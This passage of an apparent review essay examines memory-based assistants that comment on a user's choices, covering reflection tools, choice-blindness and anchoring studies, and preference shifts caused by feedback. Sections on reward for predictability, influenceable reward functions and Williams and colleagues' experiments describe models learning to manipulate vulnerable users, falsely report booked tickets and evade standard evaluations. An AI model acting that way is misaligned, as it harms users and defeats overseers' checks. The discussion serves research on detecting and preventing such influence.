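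Cahyono's most successful remedy was to have the model first list what the user needed to know, without looking at the user's profile, and then write a short answer that included those points. In a harder test, where the profile described an anxious user who liked short answers and the user also asked the model to keep it simple, this cut the share of answers that chose for the user from 60% to 15% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 40% to 0% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and from 35% to 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. An assistant could similarly work out both sides of Mara's trade-off before consulting its notes about how she likes to hear things.

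Language models wrote and checked the questions, and the only person who reviewed them was Cahyono, who isn't an expert in their subjects. The experiment also used another language model in place of human users. It made a plan from each answer, and 20 to 23% of its plans were harmful or uninformed in almost every condition, whatever the assistant remembered. The study is good evidence that memory changes what assistants tell people, but it doesn't show how often people would decide differently as a result.

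### Asking about a hypothesis

An assistant can also state its guess about the user openly and invite corrections. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) presents a system that does this. In the first study, 21 people taught the system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour in a simple game. A blue character collected apples on a grid divided into four orchards, only one of which belonged to it, and participants disagreed about when it was being respectful.

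The system worked as follows:

1. It showed the person a few examples that were as varied as possible and asked what was respectful or disrespectful about each.
2. A language model, GPT-3.5, guessed which features the person was using to decide and listed others they might consider.
3. The person explained why those features did or didn't matter to them.
4. The system found the example it was least sure about and asked the person to judge and explain that one too.
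5. The language model read the whole conversation and used it to judge new examples as that person would.

The result is a personal reward model in ordinary language, which describes Mara with a transcript instead of the logit model's two weights. Its second step could help reveal considerations that a designer has left out. After hearing Mara's reasons for her March and June decisions, the assistant might say that she seems to be comparing rent with travel time, and ask whether the street or the size of the flat also matters. She could then mention the noise, or say that neither does.

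The fourth step uses a simple measure of uncertainty. If the model gives an example a probability p of being respectful, its uncertainty is

1 − |p − (1 − p)|.

This equals 0.9 when p is 0.55 and 0.1 when p is 0.95, so the system would ask about the first example. Unlike expected information gain, this rule can pick a question whose answer the model would learn little from. Asking for an explanation partly makes up for this, because the reason for a difficult verdict may apply to many other cases.

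A second study, with nine people, used moral dilemmas for a self-driving car. After the conversation, participants in both studies judged 50 new scenarios. Blair and colleagues compared their system's predictions with those of a version that collected opinions on examples but didn't discuss hypotheses. The reflective dialogue improved accuracy by 9 to 12%.

The dialogue may have produced this improvement by helping people express what they already cared about or by changing their minds. Participants judged the new scenarios only after the dialogue, so a model that had read it would have an advantage in either case. Blair and colleagues accept that people often construct preferences in unfamiliar situations instead of recalling existing ones, and they see helping people do this as part of the system's job. That is reasonable for deciding what counts as respectful in a game about apples. It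 is more of a problem with Mara's March and June decisions, because an assistant that suggests new considerations could change what she wants and then report that her old choice was inconsistent with it.

### Looking for what someone has left out

An assistant can also prompt reflection without claiming that anything is inconsistent. Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection Before Action*, developed PROBE, a method for measuring which kinds of thought people include when they think about a decision. Three coders use it to sort each thought into one of seven categories:

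- beliefs,
- awareness of difficulties,
- feelings,
- intentions,
- experiences,
- insights from experience that bear on the decision,
- other people's perspectives.

They also mark whether the person elaborated on each thought. For example, a participant's comment that renting was hard because many landlords don't allow pets counts as elaborated, but "The housing market is so expensive right now" doesn't.

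Forty people each wrote about one of four major decisions, such as whether to have children or whether to buy a house, while a chatbot mainly encouraged them to add detail. Their reflections covered an average of 3.2 of the seven categories. Nobody covered all seven, and a few people expressed only beliefs. About 80% elaborated on fewer than half of their thoughts. The two rarest categories were the perspectives of other people and insights from experience.

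Participants nevertheless rated the breadth of their reflections at 3.9 out of 5 and the depth at 4.0, on average. Tarvirdians and colleagues conclude that people see their reflections as broader and deeper than PROBE measures them to be. The gap is suggestive, but the two scales are hard to compare because nobody has established how many categories a good decision needs. The whole study took a median of 15 minutes, and someone who has spent years deciding whether to have children may write down only the conclusion. An assistant that counted categories would measure only what Mara typed, which could be a small part of what she had thought about.

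The same researchers then built an assistant that responds to such gaps. Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reflecti-Mate*, use three main categories: internal thoughts about feelings and values, external thoughts about facts and constraints, and experiential thoughts about the past. The assistant gives each category k a score

S_k = number of thoughts + number of elaborations.

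Suppose Mara writes four external thoughts about the June flat (the rent, deposit, lease and bus route) and adds three elaborations, so the external category scores 7. She also writes, without elaborating, that she dreads moving again, so the internal category scores 1. She mentions nothing from her past, so the experiential category scores 0.

At each turn, the assistant either explores or goes deeper, choosing between the two with a fixed probability. To explore, it asks a prepared question about the category that has received the least attention, such as what experiences she has had that relate to this decision. To go deeper, it asks a follow-up question about a thought she has said little about. It is less likely to pursue a thought if her previous answers about it were short.

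The question about experience could lead Mara to bring up the March flat herself. She might remember why she paid extra and whether it was worth it, which is more than the assistant could learn by showing her the two prices. But she might talk about something else, and then the assistant would have no reason to mention the conflict.

The researchers tested Reflecti-Mate on 128 people who were facing a major decision. Everyone first wrote down their thoughts alone, then talked to an assistant for at least ten turns. Half used Reflecti-Mate, and the other half used an assistant with the same language model and aims but no running count of their thoughts.

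Among Reflecti-Mate users, 72% agreed that the assistant's questions helped them integrate "head, heart, and gut", compared with 44% of the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many said the questions helped them elaborate (72% and 79%). The assistant without the running count drew people towards analytical language whatever style they had started with, and those who had begun by writing mostly about their emotions used far fewer emotional words. With Reflecti-Mate, people used a more even balance of analytical, emotional and intuitive words, and their original style usually remained the most prominent.

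Part of that balance probably comes from the assistant's questions. The researchers counted words, and their measure of intuition included past-tense verbs. People who are asked about past experiences and feelings will use the past tense and name emotions. One of the prepared questions asked what the person's heart wanted, which may have made people more likely to agree later that the assistant had helped to integrate head, heart and gut. Tarvirdians and colleagues acknowledge that word counts show how people express themselves, not how they reach decisions. They also didn't follow up on what people decided.

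The comparison model was instructed to broaden people's thinking and look for what they had overlooked, but it mostly got them to analyse more. Mara's assistant might do the same by repeatedly asking her to justify her refusal in terms of euros and minutes, when she really refused because she disliked the flat.

### A reflection agent compared with journaling

A randomised trial of career reflection provides some of the best evidence on what these assistants do in practice. Over four days, young adults chose a career goal, picked an obstacle and a strategy, planned three steps, and imagined their future selves. Half did this in conversation with an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and half wrote answers to nearly identical questions in an online form. The researchers ran the trial first with students and then with a national US sample, in which 224 people finished.

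Both formats seemed to help from day to day. In the larger sample, however, people who used the agent ended up slightly less committed to their career plans, and slightly more doubtful about them, than people who wrote in a journal (standardised effects between 0.04 and 0.08). The agent's users also reported a weaker sense of purpose and meaning in life, though they were a little more flexible about their careers. People wrote about 1,400 words in either format, but journaling was much cheaper.

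Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, looked for an explanation in all 17,930 turns of the agent's conversations with 185 participants. They checked language models' labels against those of two human coders, then used the models to label what each turn did. The agent had different instructions in the two versions of the trial, so the researchers could compare them.

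| | Students | National sample |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction about challenging people | None | Ask "gently challenging" questions |
| Turns in which the agent challenged the person | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Instruction about praise | Don't overdo it | Don't automatically validate everything |
| Turns with praise or reassurance | 84% | 52% |
| Instruction about length | Avoid long replies | One or two sentences |
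| Replies of at most two sentences | 24% | 72% |
| Requests for a decision, per person | 4.8 | 10.1 |

The agent mostly kept to its two-sentence limit, but the instruction to challenge people appeared to have no effect. In the national sample, 55% of participants never received a challenging question. A challenge meant raising a doubt that the person hadn't, for example by asking what they would do if a plan they were happy with failed. When people took a position, the agent affirmed it 42 times as often as it challenged it. The two human coders often disagreed about which turns were challenges, so the exact rate of challenges is uncertain, but it was clearly very low.

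A message about Mara's March decision is a challenge in this sense, so adding a line to a general assistant's instructions may not be enough to create a choice monitor. The agent's memory worked well enough, since three-quarters of the later sessions opened with a recap of the person's previous decision. But an assistant like this could correctly recall that Mara had paid €100 in March and still congratulate her on refusing to pay €60 in June. GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, and newer ones may follow such instructions better, but a designer would have to check their conversations to find out.

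Asking for a decision was the only behaviour reliably associated with a worse outcome. Nepal and colleagues define this as asking someone to settle on one goal, obstacle, strategy or step. Among 107 people in the national sample, those who received one standard deviation more of these requests reported 0.25 standard deviations more doubt at the end, after accounting for their initial doubt, age and gender. The lack of challenge doesn't seem to explain why people became more doubtful. Praise doesn't seem to explain it either, since people who received a lot of it did no worse than people who received less.

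The conversations make this plausible. In one exchange, the agent asked whether reaching out for advice or applying widely would work better. The person said a combination of both, and the agent asked them to pick one anyway. People answered 15% of requests for a decision like this or by saying they didn't know. The agent almost always asked again, and just over half of the repeated requests produced a commitment. People worded these commitments less firmly than their other decisions (3.8 compared with about 4.3 on a five-point scale of certainty). Nearly half of all requests for a decision also included praise, sometimes for one of the options.

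The form in the journaling condition prompted people for the same decisions, but only once, and it accepted whatever they wrote. Nepal and colleagues suggest that people respond to a conversational agent somewhat as they would to a person, so not answering its question feels like refusing someone. They also cite research suggesting that people are less committed to choices made under pressure.

The researchers are cautious about saying that the requests caused the doubt, because the trial randomly assigned people to the agent or the journal, but not to a number of requests. Someone who was already indecisive would avoid choosing, so they would receive more requests and might end up more doubtful anyway. Accounting for initial doubt only partly deals with this. The link was the only one of 32 that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and it weakened to 0.13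 when the researchers left out the planning day, which had the most requests. It was also weaker and not statistically significant among the students. Nothing the agent did predicted how people felt on the same evening or a month later. The researchers had also predicted that people who received more requests would keep more career options open and feel more torn by other people's advice, but the results supported neither prediction.

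Whether more doubt is a bad result depends on what the assistant is for. The career programme was meant to help people commit to a plan, so the researchers had reason to count doubt against it. But if Mara is about to sign a lease she would regret, some doubt would be useful. The trial didn't measure whether the plans people came to doubt were good.

Still, the findings suggest changing how an assistant asks about a conflict. Asking Mara whether to keep her decision, change it or correct the model requires another decision from her, and she should be able to leave the question unanswered. Nepal and colleagues recommend that an agent ask only once, accept "I'm not sure" as an answer, and never praise an option while asking someone to choose. To ensure that people hear some challenges, they propose giving a second language model the single task of raising one counterpoint per session, and recording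 whether it does. They haven't tested these rules, but anyone with the transcripts could check whether an assistant followed them.

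## How feedback can change the preferences it describes

When an assistant comments on a user's preferences, it can affect the choices it later learns from. Suppose Mara takes a taxi instead of a bus on 70 of every 100 trips across town, and her assistant tells her, "You usually value your time more than your money." She hadn't thought of herself that way, but it sounds right, and over the next few months she takes a taxi on 85 of every 100 trips. When the assistant refits its preference model, the new choices confirm what it told her.

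Choices influenced by feedback also make the model more extreme. Suppose a taxi costs €10 more than the bus and saves 20 minutes, and €10 is worth one point in the logit model. If Mara takes the taxi 70% of the time, its score is 0.85 points higher than the bus's, so 20 minutes are worth about €18 to her. If feedback raises her taxi use to 85%, the lead grows to 1.73 points and the 20 minutes are worth about €27. The model's probability of a bus ride falls from 30% to 15%. If the assistant questions any choice with a probability below 20%, it will start asking about her bus rides, which may push her further towards taxis.

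The comment may have helped Mara notice something true about herself, she may have become busier at work, or she may be living up to the comment's description of her. Her choice history would look the same in each case. Only a change that the assistant helped to cause counts as a preference shift. The best evidence for such shifts comes from experiments with adverts, photographs and prices rather than personal assistants.

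### Adverts that describe the reader

People who know that a company picked an advert because of their browsing can guess what the company thinks of them. *An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) calls such an advert an implied social label. In four studies, people adjusted how they saw themselves to match the label, and this affected their interest in the product and other related behaviour. In one experiment, people felt more environmentally conscious after receiving a targeted advert for a "green" product, according to Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself*. This happened only when they knew that the advert was based on their browsing.

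Explicit labels can have a similar effect. In an article for The Conversation, the researchers describe an older study in which people were more likely to donate a second time if someone had called them "charitable" after their first donation.

Summers and colleagues found the effect only when the label had a plausible connection to what people had already done. If Mara's assistant told her that she loved long bus rides, she would probably think it was broken. A fairly accurate preference model is therefore more likely to influence her than a poor one, and will tend to push her towards what she already does most.

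An assistant's comment is more explicit than an advert, and the assistant can support it with a list of Mara's taxi rides, so the effect could be stronger. But Mara can also argue with the assistant, which might weaken the effect.

### Defending choices they never made

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The researchers handed over the chosen photograph and asked people to explain their choice. On some trials, they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. The 120 students noticed only 13% of the switches immediately and mentioned about another 10% afterwards, according to Lumen Learning, a publisher of course materials. In most of the remaining cases, the students explained why they preferred a face they had turned down.

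The researchers call this choice blindness. Hall, Johansson and colleagues also found it with jam and tea in *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010). Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the two jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested whether switching photographs after a choice affects later choices. Forty people chose one face from each of 15 pairs. They explained their choice for six of the pairs, and in three of those six the researchers had switched the photographs. Participants rated both faces in these pairs, then chose from all 15 pairs again with no photographs switched.

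| What happened the first time | Chose the same face again |
|---|---|
| No switch | 93.3% |
| Switch | 56.6% |
| Switch that the person noticed | 82.5% |
| Switch that the person didn't notice | 43.8% |

When people hadn't noticed the switch, they more often picked the face they had originally rejected than the one they had chosen. Some of the difference between the last two rows may arise because people with weak preferences are less likely to notice a switch. That can't explain the difference between the first two rows, since the researchers assigned the switches at random. The effect persisted when participants rated the faces individually at the end. The rejected faces averaged 5.2 out of 10 after a switch and 4.6 without one.

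People who receive the wrong photograph also look at it for longer, which might make them like it more. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment with another 40 people. They switched photographs for half the group as before, and openly gave the other half some of the photographs they had rejected to look at for ten seconds. People repeated their original choice about 62% of the time after a switch and 78% of the time after looking at the rejected face without a switch. The difference was statistically significant, but the estimate is not very precise because each group had only 20 people.

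Johansson and colleagues favour the explanation that people work out what they like partly from what they believe they chose. If they are right, a mistake by the assistant could change Mara's preferences. Suppose the assistant records that she turned down a flat in April because of the commute, when the real reason was the kitchen. If it reminds her of this in July, she may accept the false reason, defend it and give more weight to commuting from then on. Showing her the original messages, as Yun and colleagues suggest, would give her a better chance of catching the error.

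Not everyone who misses a switch adopts the new preference. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, an experiment on investments and pensions, 20% of the responses from people who hadn't noticed a switch implied a significant change in preferences, while 62% were consistent with the original ones.

In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out a statistical flaw in older evidence that choosing something makes people like it more. In a typical experiment, people rated some pictures, chose between two they had rated similarly, and then rated them all again. They usually rated the chosen picture higher than before and the rejected one lower. But a choice also reveals which picture someone already preferred, and the second ratings are likely to move in that direction even if the choice had no effect. Chen and Risen found the same pattern when people made the choice after both ratings,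 too late to influence either.

The card trick avoids this problem because the researchers decide which choice a person believes they made. Other corrected experiments also show an effect, though Johansson and colleagues cite an average of only 0.26 standard deviations across four of them. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman titled their later meta-analysis of experiments without the flaw *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*.

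### Consistent answers from a random number

A person's choices can be consistent with one another even when they started from an arbitrary number. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might have to buy one of the products.

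The amount students would pay depended on an irrelevant number. Those with numbers in the top fifth would pay an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above an ordinary one.

A second experiment used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price. After hearing a sample, 132 people stated the smallest payment they would accept to hear it again for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Some had first answered a hypothetical question about hearing it again for either 10 or 50 cents. People who had considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, compared with about 40 cents for those who had considered 10.

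The computer in this experiment also checked for consistency. After people named a price, it asked whether they would accept 5 cents less or 5 cents more. If their answers didn't fit the price, it pointed this out and asked them to reconsider. The starting number still affected their prices. A similar check on Mara's decisions could make them consistent without bringing them closer to what she values.

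Ariely and colleagues suggest that people often begin with a range of acceptable prices. Something arbitrary can settle the first decision within that range, which then becomes a precedent for later ones. They point out that someone who remembered every past choice and wanted transitive preferences would never violate transitivity. But that person might only be following their own precedents.

A choice monitor provides that kind of memory. Mara may have paid €100 in March because it was the first price an agent mentioned. Each time her assistant brings up the March decision, she has another reason to treat €100 as the right price for 20 minutes. If her choices become more consistent over the year, the assistant may have helped her discover what her time is worth or reinforced the price the agent mentioned.

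Later experiments raise doubts about the size of the effect. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis used the same method and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries (*On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*). Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) note that starting numbers reliably affect people's estimates of facts, but that studies of their effect on preferences have been inconsistent (*The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*). The threefold difference in the price of a keyboard is therefore a poor guide to how much an old rent would influence Mara.

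### The reward for making someone predictable

An assistant can have an incentive to change its user even if its designers only want accurate predictions. Before the comment about time and money, the assistant could predict "taxi" for every trip and be right 70% of the time. Afterwards, the same prediction is right 85% of the time, so the assistant has become more accurate without learning anything about Mara.

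The assistant could have gained as much accuracy by learning when she takes the bus. Suppose 25 of her 100 trips are on sunny days, and she takes the bus on 20 of those but on only 10 of the other 75. An assistant that noticed this would predict "bus" on sunny days and "taxi" otherwise, and would be right 85 times.

| | Correct predictions | Trips by taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts "taxi", says nothing | 70 | 70 |
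| Learns about the weather, says nothing | 85 | 70 |
| Always predicts "taxi", tells Mara she values time over money | 85 | 85 |

A designer who looked only at accuracy would rate the last two equally. Scoring the assistant on its stated probabilities wouldn't help, because it would still get a better score for having made the comment. If its probability that the person takes the taxi rises from 0.7 before the comment to 0.85 after it, its uncertainty about each trip falls from 0.88 bits to 0.61.

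The incentive also favors comments that reinforce what the user already does most often. If the assistant had told Mara that she was careful with money and moved her 15 points the other way, she would have taken the taxi on 55 trips, and always predicting "taxi" would have been right only 55% of the time. A comment that discourages a habit improves accuracy only if it is strong enough to reverse the habit.

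The assistant can change a person's preferences without planning to. If reinforcement learning rewards it for correct predictions and its comments are among the actions it can take, training will favour comments that happen to make people more predictable. Training a model only to fit past choices, when it makes no comments, creates no such incentive. But developers could create the same incentive by accident if they tried several versions of the assistant on real users and kept the most accurate.

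### When actions change how the user judges them

Researchers who use reinforcement learning usually assume that the reward function stays fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and adds the person's cognitive state θ to the model. θ covers anything that affects how the person judges what happens, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the system's actions can change both θ and the outside world.

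Someone then has to decide which θ should judge each step. With T steps numbered from 0, three obvious answers are to maximise one of these sums:

- initial preferences: Σ R_θ₀(step t),
- current preferences: Σ R_θₜ(step t),
- final preferences: Σ R_θ_T(step t).

An example shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose Mara can be either thrifty or hurried. Each month, her assistant either stays neutral or repeatedly tells her that she values her time more than her money. She ends up thrifty after a neutral month and hurried after a month of being told this. She judges the months as follows.

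| | Neutral month | Month of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mara when thrifty | 1 | −2 |
| Mara when hurried | 0 | 3 |

She starts out thrifty, and the assistant looks a year ahead.

| Preferences that judge each month | Twelve neutral months | Twelve months of labels | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 12 | −24 | Stays neutral |
| Current | 12 | 31 | Labels her |
| Final | 12 | 36 | Labels her |

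If the assistant judges each month by the preferences Mara has at the time, it accepts a bad first month because she will be hurried by then and enjoy the next eleven. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. The first exposure loses 100 points by his original standards and each later one gains 100, so the total is positive from the third step. They argue that training recommender systems on clicks resembles pursuing this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

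Judging the system by people's final preferences gives it even more freedom to influence them. Mara's assistant would benefit from the labels after a single month, because only the hurried Mara would judge it. Carroll and colleagues say this resembles the usual way of training language models on human feedback, in which people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

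Serving initial preferences looks safest in the table only because Mara started out thrifty. If another app had made her hurried first, the assistant would keep labelling her to keep her that way, even if she began to drift back. Serving initial preferences can also lead a system to change someone. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would talk him into becoming a poet and keep encouraging him after he came to hate it.

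Making the assistant plan less far ahead helps in some cases. Over one or two months, an assistant that went by Mara's current preferences would stay neutral, because the benefit of the labels would come too late to count. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a class of simple problems with two sets of preferences, a system that goes by current preferences will influence the person if it plans far enough ahead and the person's average reward is higher after the change. But a system that doesn't plan far ahead may choose a misleading headline because it gets a click today, without accounting for the loss of the reader's trust later.

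Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are tiny and assume that the system knows exactly how people's preferences change. They prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with real users. The mathematics also doesn't settle the moral question of which version of Mara the assistant ought to serve.

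### Models trained on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a language model learns directly from its users' approval. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models playing the users. In each round, the researchers collected conversations and ratings from the latest version of the model, then trained it to produce more of what users liked.

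The model started out almost entirely well behaved. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage simulated users who wanted support for harmful habits such as drug use. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who did so enjoyed it and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead. It influenced their actions because the results improved its later ratings, much as labelling Mara improves the assistant's later scores. (The researchers accept that this particular setting is unrealistic.)

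The researchers then made most of the simulated users harder to exploit. Even when only 2% of users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background and give them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. An average across all users could similarly hide that an assistant was changing the few who were easiest to influence.

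Two attempts to prevent the behaviour had limited success. Adding conventional safety training improved the model's scores on standard tests but barely reduced the harmful encouragement, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful from the training data worked better in some settings. But in a task where the model's attempts to book tickets failed, it stopped falsely reporting that it had booked them and started talking users out of the trip.

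Williams and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but they didn't test them with real users. They cite another 2024 study, by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led language models to mislead real people about whether answers were correct. Much more capable models have come out since, so the exact behaviours are less informative than their cause, which is that a system gains by influencing the people who score it.

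A choice monitor would be especially vulnerable to this. If Mara gives a thumbs-down whenever her assistant points out an inconsistency, training on her ratings will teach it to stop. If she likes hearing that she is decisive and values her time, it will learn to tell her that instead.

### Comparing users with and without feedback

The most direct way to detect a preference shift is to give the feedback to a randomly chosen group of users and withhold it from the rest. If both groups start by taking taxis on 70% of trips, and the group that receives feedback rises to 85% while the other stays at 70%, the feedback caused the difference, because an outside cause such as a busier season at work would affect both groups.

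About a hundred independent choices in each group would probably be enough to detect a gap of 15 points. Detecting a gap of 3 points would take several thousand, and more if many of the choices came from the same people. A company with many users could collect that many choices about taxis, but is unlikely to collect enough about flats. The comparison would also measure only the average effect, which might be zero if the comments made half the users more hurried and the other half thriftier.

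For one user, the assistant could stop commenting in randomly chosen weeks, and its designers could score its predictions only on choices from those weeks. If the effect of its comments on Mara ended as soon as the comments did, the version that had labelled her would again be right 70% of the time and the version that had learned about the weather would stay at 85%, which would remove the incentive to make her more predictable.

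But a comment can continue to influence someone long after it is made. Johansson and colleagues mention an experiment in which people thought they were choosing between holiday destinations flashed too quickly to see, but the screen had shown only meaningless symbols. Some of the resulting changes in their ratings remained three years later. If Mara still thinks of herself as someone who values time over money, her decisions in weeks without comments will still reflect the earlier ones. Using a separate group of users who never receive comments would avoid this problem, but those users would miss any benefits.

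### Penalising a predicted shift

Designers can also subtract points when they expect the assistant to change someone's preferences. In the example with thrifty and hurried Mara, a year of labels scores 31 points by her current preferences and a neutral year scores 12. She spends 11 of the labelled months in the hurried state. A penalty of 1 point for each of those months lowers the labelled year's score to 20, which is still higher than the neutral year's. A penalty of 2 points lowers it to 9, so the neutral year scores higher.

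Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They compared recommenders trained with and without a penalty and judged the recommendations against three versions of the users' preferences.

| Preferences used to judge the recommendations | Without a penalty | With a penalty |
|---|---|---|
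| The ones users ended up with at each point | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The ones they started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The ones they would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender without a penalty scored higher only when judged by the preferences it had helped to shape. The penalty lowered that score by about 30% and greatly improved the other two scores. A company that measured only its users' current satisfaction would see the penalty as a loss.

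To apply a penalty, the system has to predict what people would have wanted if they hadn't used it. It could do this fairly well for simulated users, but for Mara it would need evidence like that from the comparison groups. If it underestimated how much a comment would affect her, the penalty would be too small. The designer also has to choose the size of the penalty, and a large one would discourage useful changes. If a conversation helped Mara realise that she can't sleep on a noisy street, she would want different flats afterwards, and a simple penalty would apply to this change as to any other.

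### Giving no credit for influence

Another approach is to remove the reward for influence instead of balancing it with a penalty. Carroll and colleagues describe an objective that judges each step by the preferences the person would have had if the system had done nothing. It is similar to one that Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2022. In the example, Mara would have stayed thrifty, so a year of labels scores −24 and a neutral year scores 12. Turning her into someone who enjoys the labels would not raise the assistant's score. Unlike an objective based on her initial preferences, this one also accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, for example if a new job would have left her short of time.

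However, it would get no credit for helping her reach a better view than she would have reached alone, which is the purpose of an assistant that prompts reflection. It could also change her. Derek would have kept his ambition to be a poet if the system had done nothing, so a system judged by that ambition would push him into a life he would hate.

The most cautious of the eight objectives allows an action only if every version of the person that the system could produce would like it at least as much as the system doing nothing. Both the thrifty and the hurried Mara would want to know about a hidden fee in a lease, so the assistant could tell her about it, but it could not keep telling her that she values time over money, because the thrifty Mara would object. In several of Carroll and colleagues' examples, only doing nothing passes this test. They suggest that in such cases designers should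 consider whether to build the system at all.

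## Autonomy and manipulation

An assistant has to influence people to be useful. Whether a particular influence is acceptable depends partly on what makes a decision someone's own, and philosophers disagree about that.

### What makes a decision one's own

Autonomy means governing one's decisions by values and reasons one accepts as one's own. The philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin hold that people act autonomously if, on reflection, they endorse the motive that moves them. Suppose Mara refused the June flat because spending money makes her anxious. The refusal is fully hers if she is glad to be careful with money, but less clearly hers if she wishes she could get rid of the anxiety, even though nobody forced her. A message comparing her decisions in March and June can help by getting her to think about her motive. It doesn't have to make her consistent, since she could endorse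 both decisions.

But if an assistant spent months telling Mara that she values her time more than her money, she might come to endorse that description wholeheartedly. John Christman and other philosophers therefore consider how a person came to hold a value as well as whether she endorses it. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) proposes a minimum condition of this kind, that people must be able to become aware that their values have shifted. Otherwise they can't judge whether the change fits their deepest commitments.

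Such changes are easy to miss. Buijsman and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model biased towards one side. Their posts and the opinions they gave afterwards tended to lean the same way. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it contradicted that view. If history matters, then an assistant that has commented on Mara's choices for a year should show her how her choices have changed since the comments began, as well as what she chose in March and June.

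Buijsman and colleagues describe autonomy as a combination of authentic values and skill in a particular kind of decision, including the ability to notice when one's judgement is going wrong. An inconsistency message could warn Mara of a problem she hadn't noticed. But if she relies on the assistant to catch her mistakes, she may stop looking for them. In one study that Buijsman and colleagues cite, students gave better feedback on each other's work with AI prompts, and did significantly worse once the prompts stopped. The study was too short to show a lasting loss of skill. Some lost skills hardly matter, such as mental arithmetic now that people have calculators.

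An assistant can satisfy one of these accounts and fail another. If Mara let it choose all her flats and was happy with this, she might meet the endorsement condition while becoming steadily worse at choosing a flat herself.

### The case for an assistant that asks questions

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, argues that people face more complicated choices than they can handle well, so they may lose agency, meaning the ability to act effectively, if they refuse AI help. But accepting it may make them lose autonomy if someone else's priorities determine how their choices look, a situation he calls "autocomplete for life".

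He doubts that personalised nudges are the answer, partly because the public can't easily hold anyone to account for them. People can argue about whether a sugary drink should carry a warning that everyone sees, but they have no particular message to argue about when each person gets a different one.

Koralus would prefer an assistant that behaves like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students face the main questions on a subject but doesn't try to win them over. The students may reach a different conclusion from the tutor's. A change of mind can still be your own even if somebody else asked the question that led to it. Koralus calls the goal "erotetic equilibrium", in which your judgement would stay the same whichever relevant question you considered next.

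For Mara, the relevant questions might include why she paid extra in March and what else she could do with €60 a month. If she would still refuse the June flat after considering them, her judgement is in equilibrium, however odd it looks beside her judgement in March. She doesn't have to consider every possible question. Koralus points out that people enjoying dinner with friends aren't obliged to ask whether they would have had a better time at another table.

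Koralus also recognises that true information can lead people astray. In his example, a hurried food delivery customer would normally order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would stick with that choice on reflection. A banner showing the day's most popular dishes makes the customer afraid of missing out, and they order something else. Koralus therefore requires the system to aim to help people reach judgements they would still hold after further questions.

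That is a sensible aim, but users can't see it. Koralus accepts that a tutor's own views affect which questions come up. This is fairly harmless in a tutorial, because the tutor has nothing to sell. A company with flats to let could ask equally thoughtful questions but choose ones that help it fill them.

On the other hand, Mara will face people with something to sell whether or not she has an assistant. Ludwig and colleagues argue that companies can reword their offers faster than regulators can respond, and that an algorithm on the customer's side could keep up. They had a language model rewrite the terms of two credit cards in plainer language, with the most important information first. They expect customers to understand the new versions better but didn't test this. Still, an assistant should be compared with the adverts, listings and letting agents that Mara would otherwise face alone,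 not with a world free of influence.

### Whether past choices have any authority

One objection is that Mara has no reason to make her choices consistent with her earlier ones. The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that behavioural economists wrongly assume each person has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, held back only by psychological errors. If there is no such agent, two conflicting choices don't show that either was a mistake. This objection goes further than Sen's point about how to describe the options, because it applies even when the description is right.

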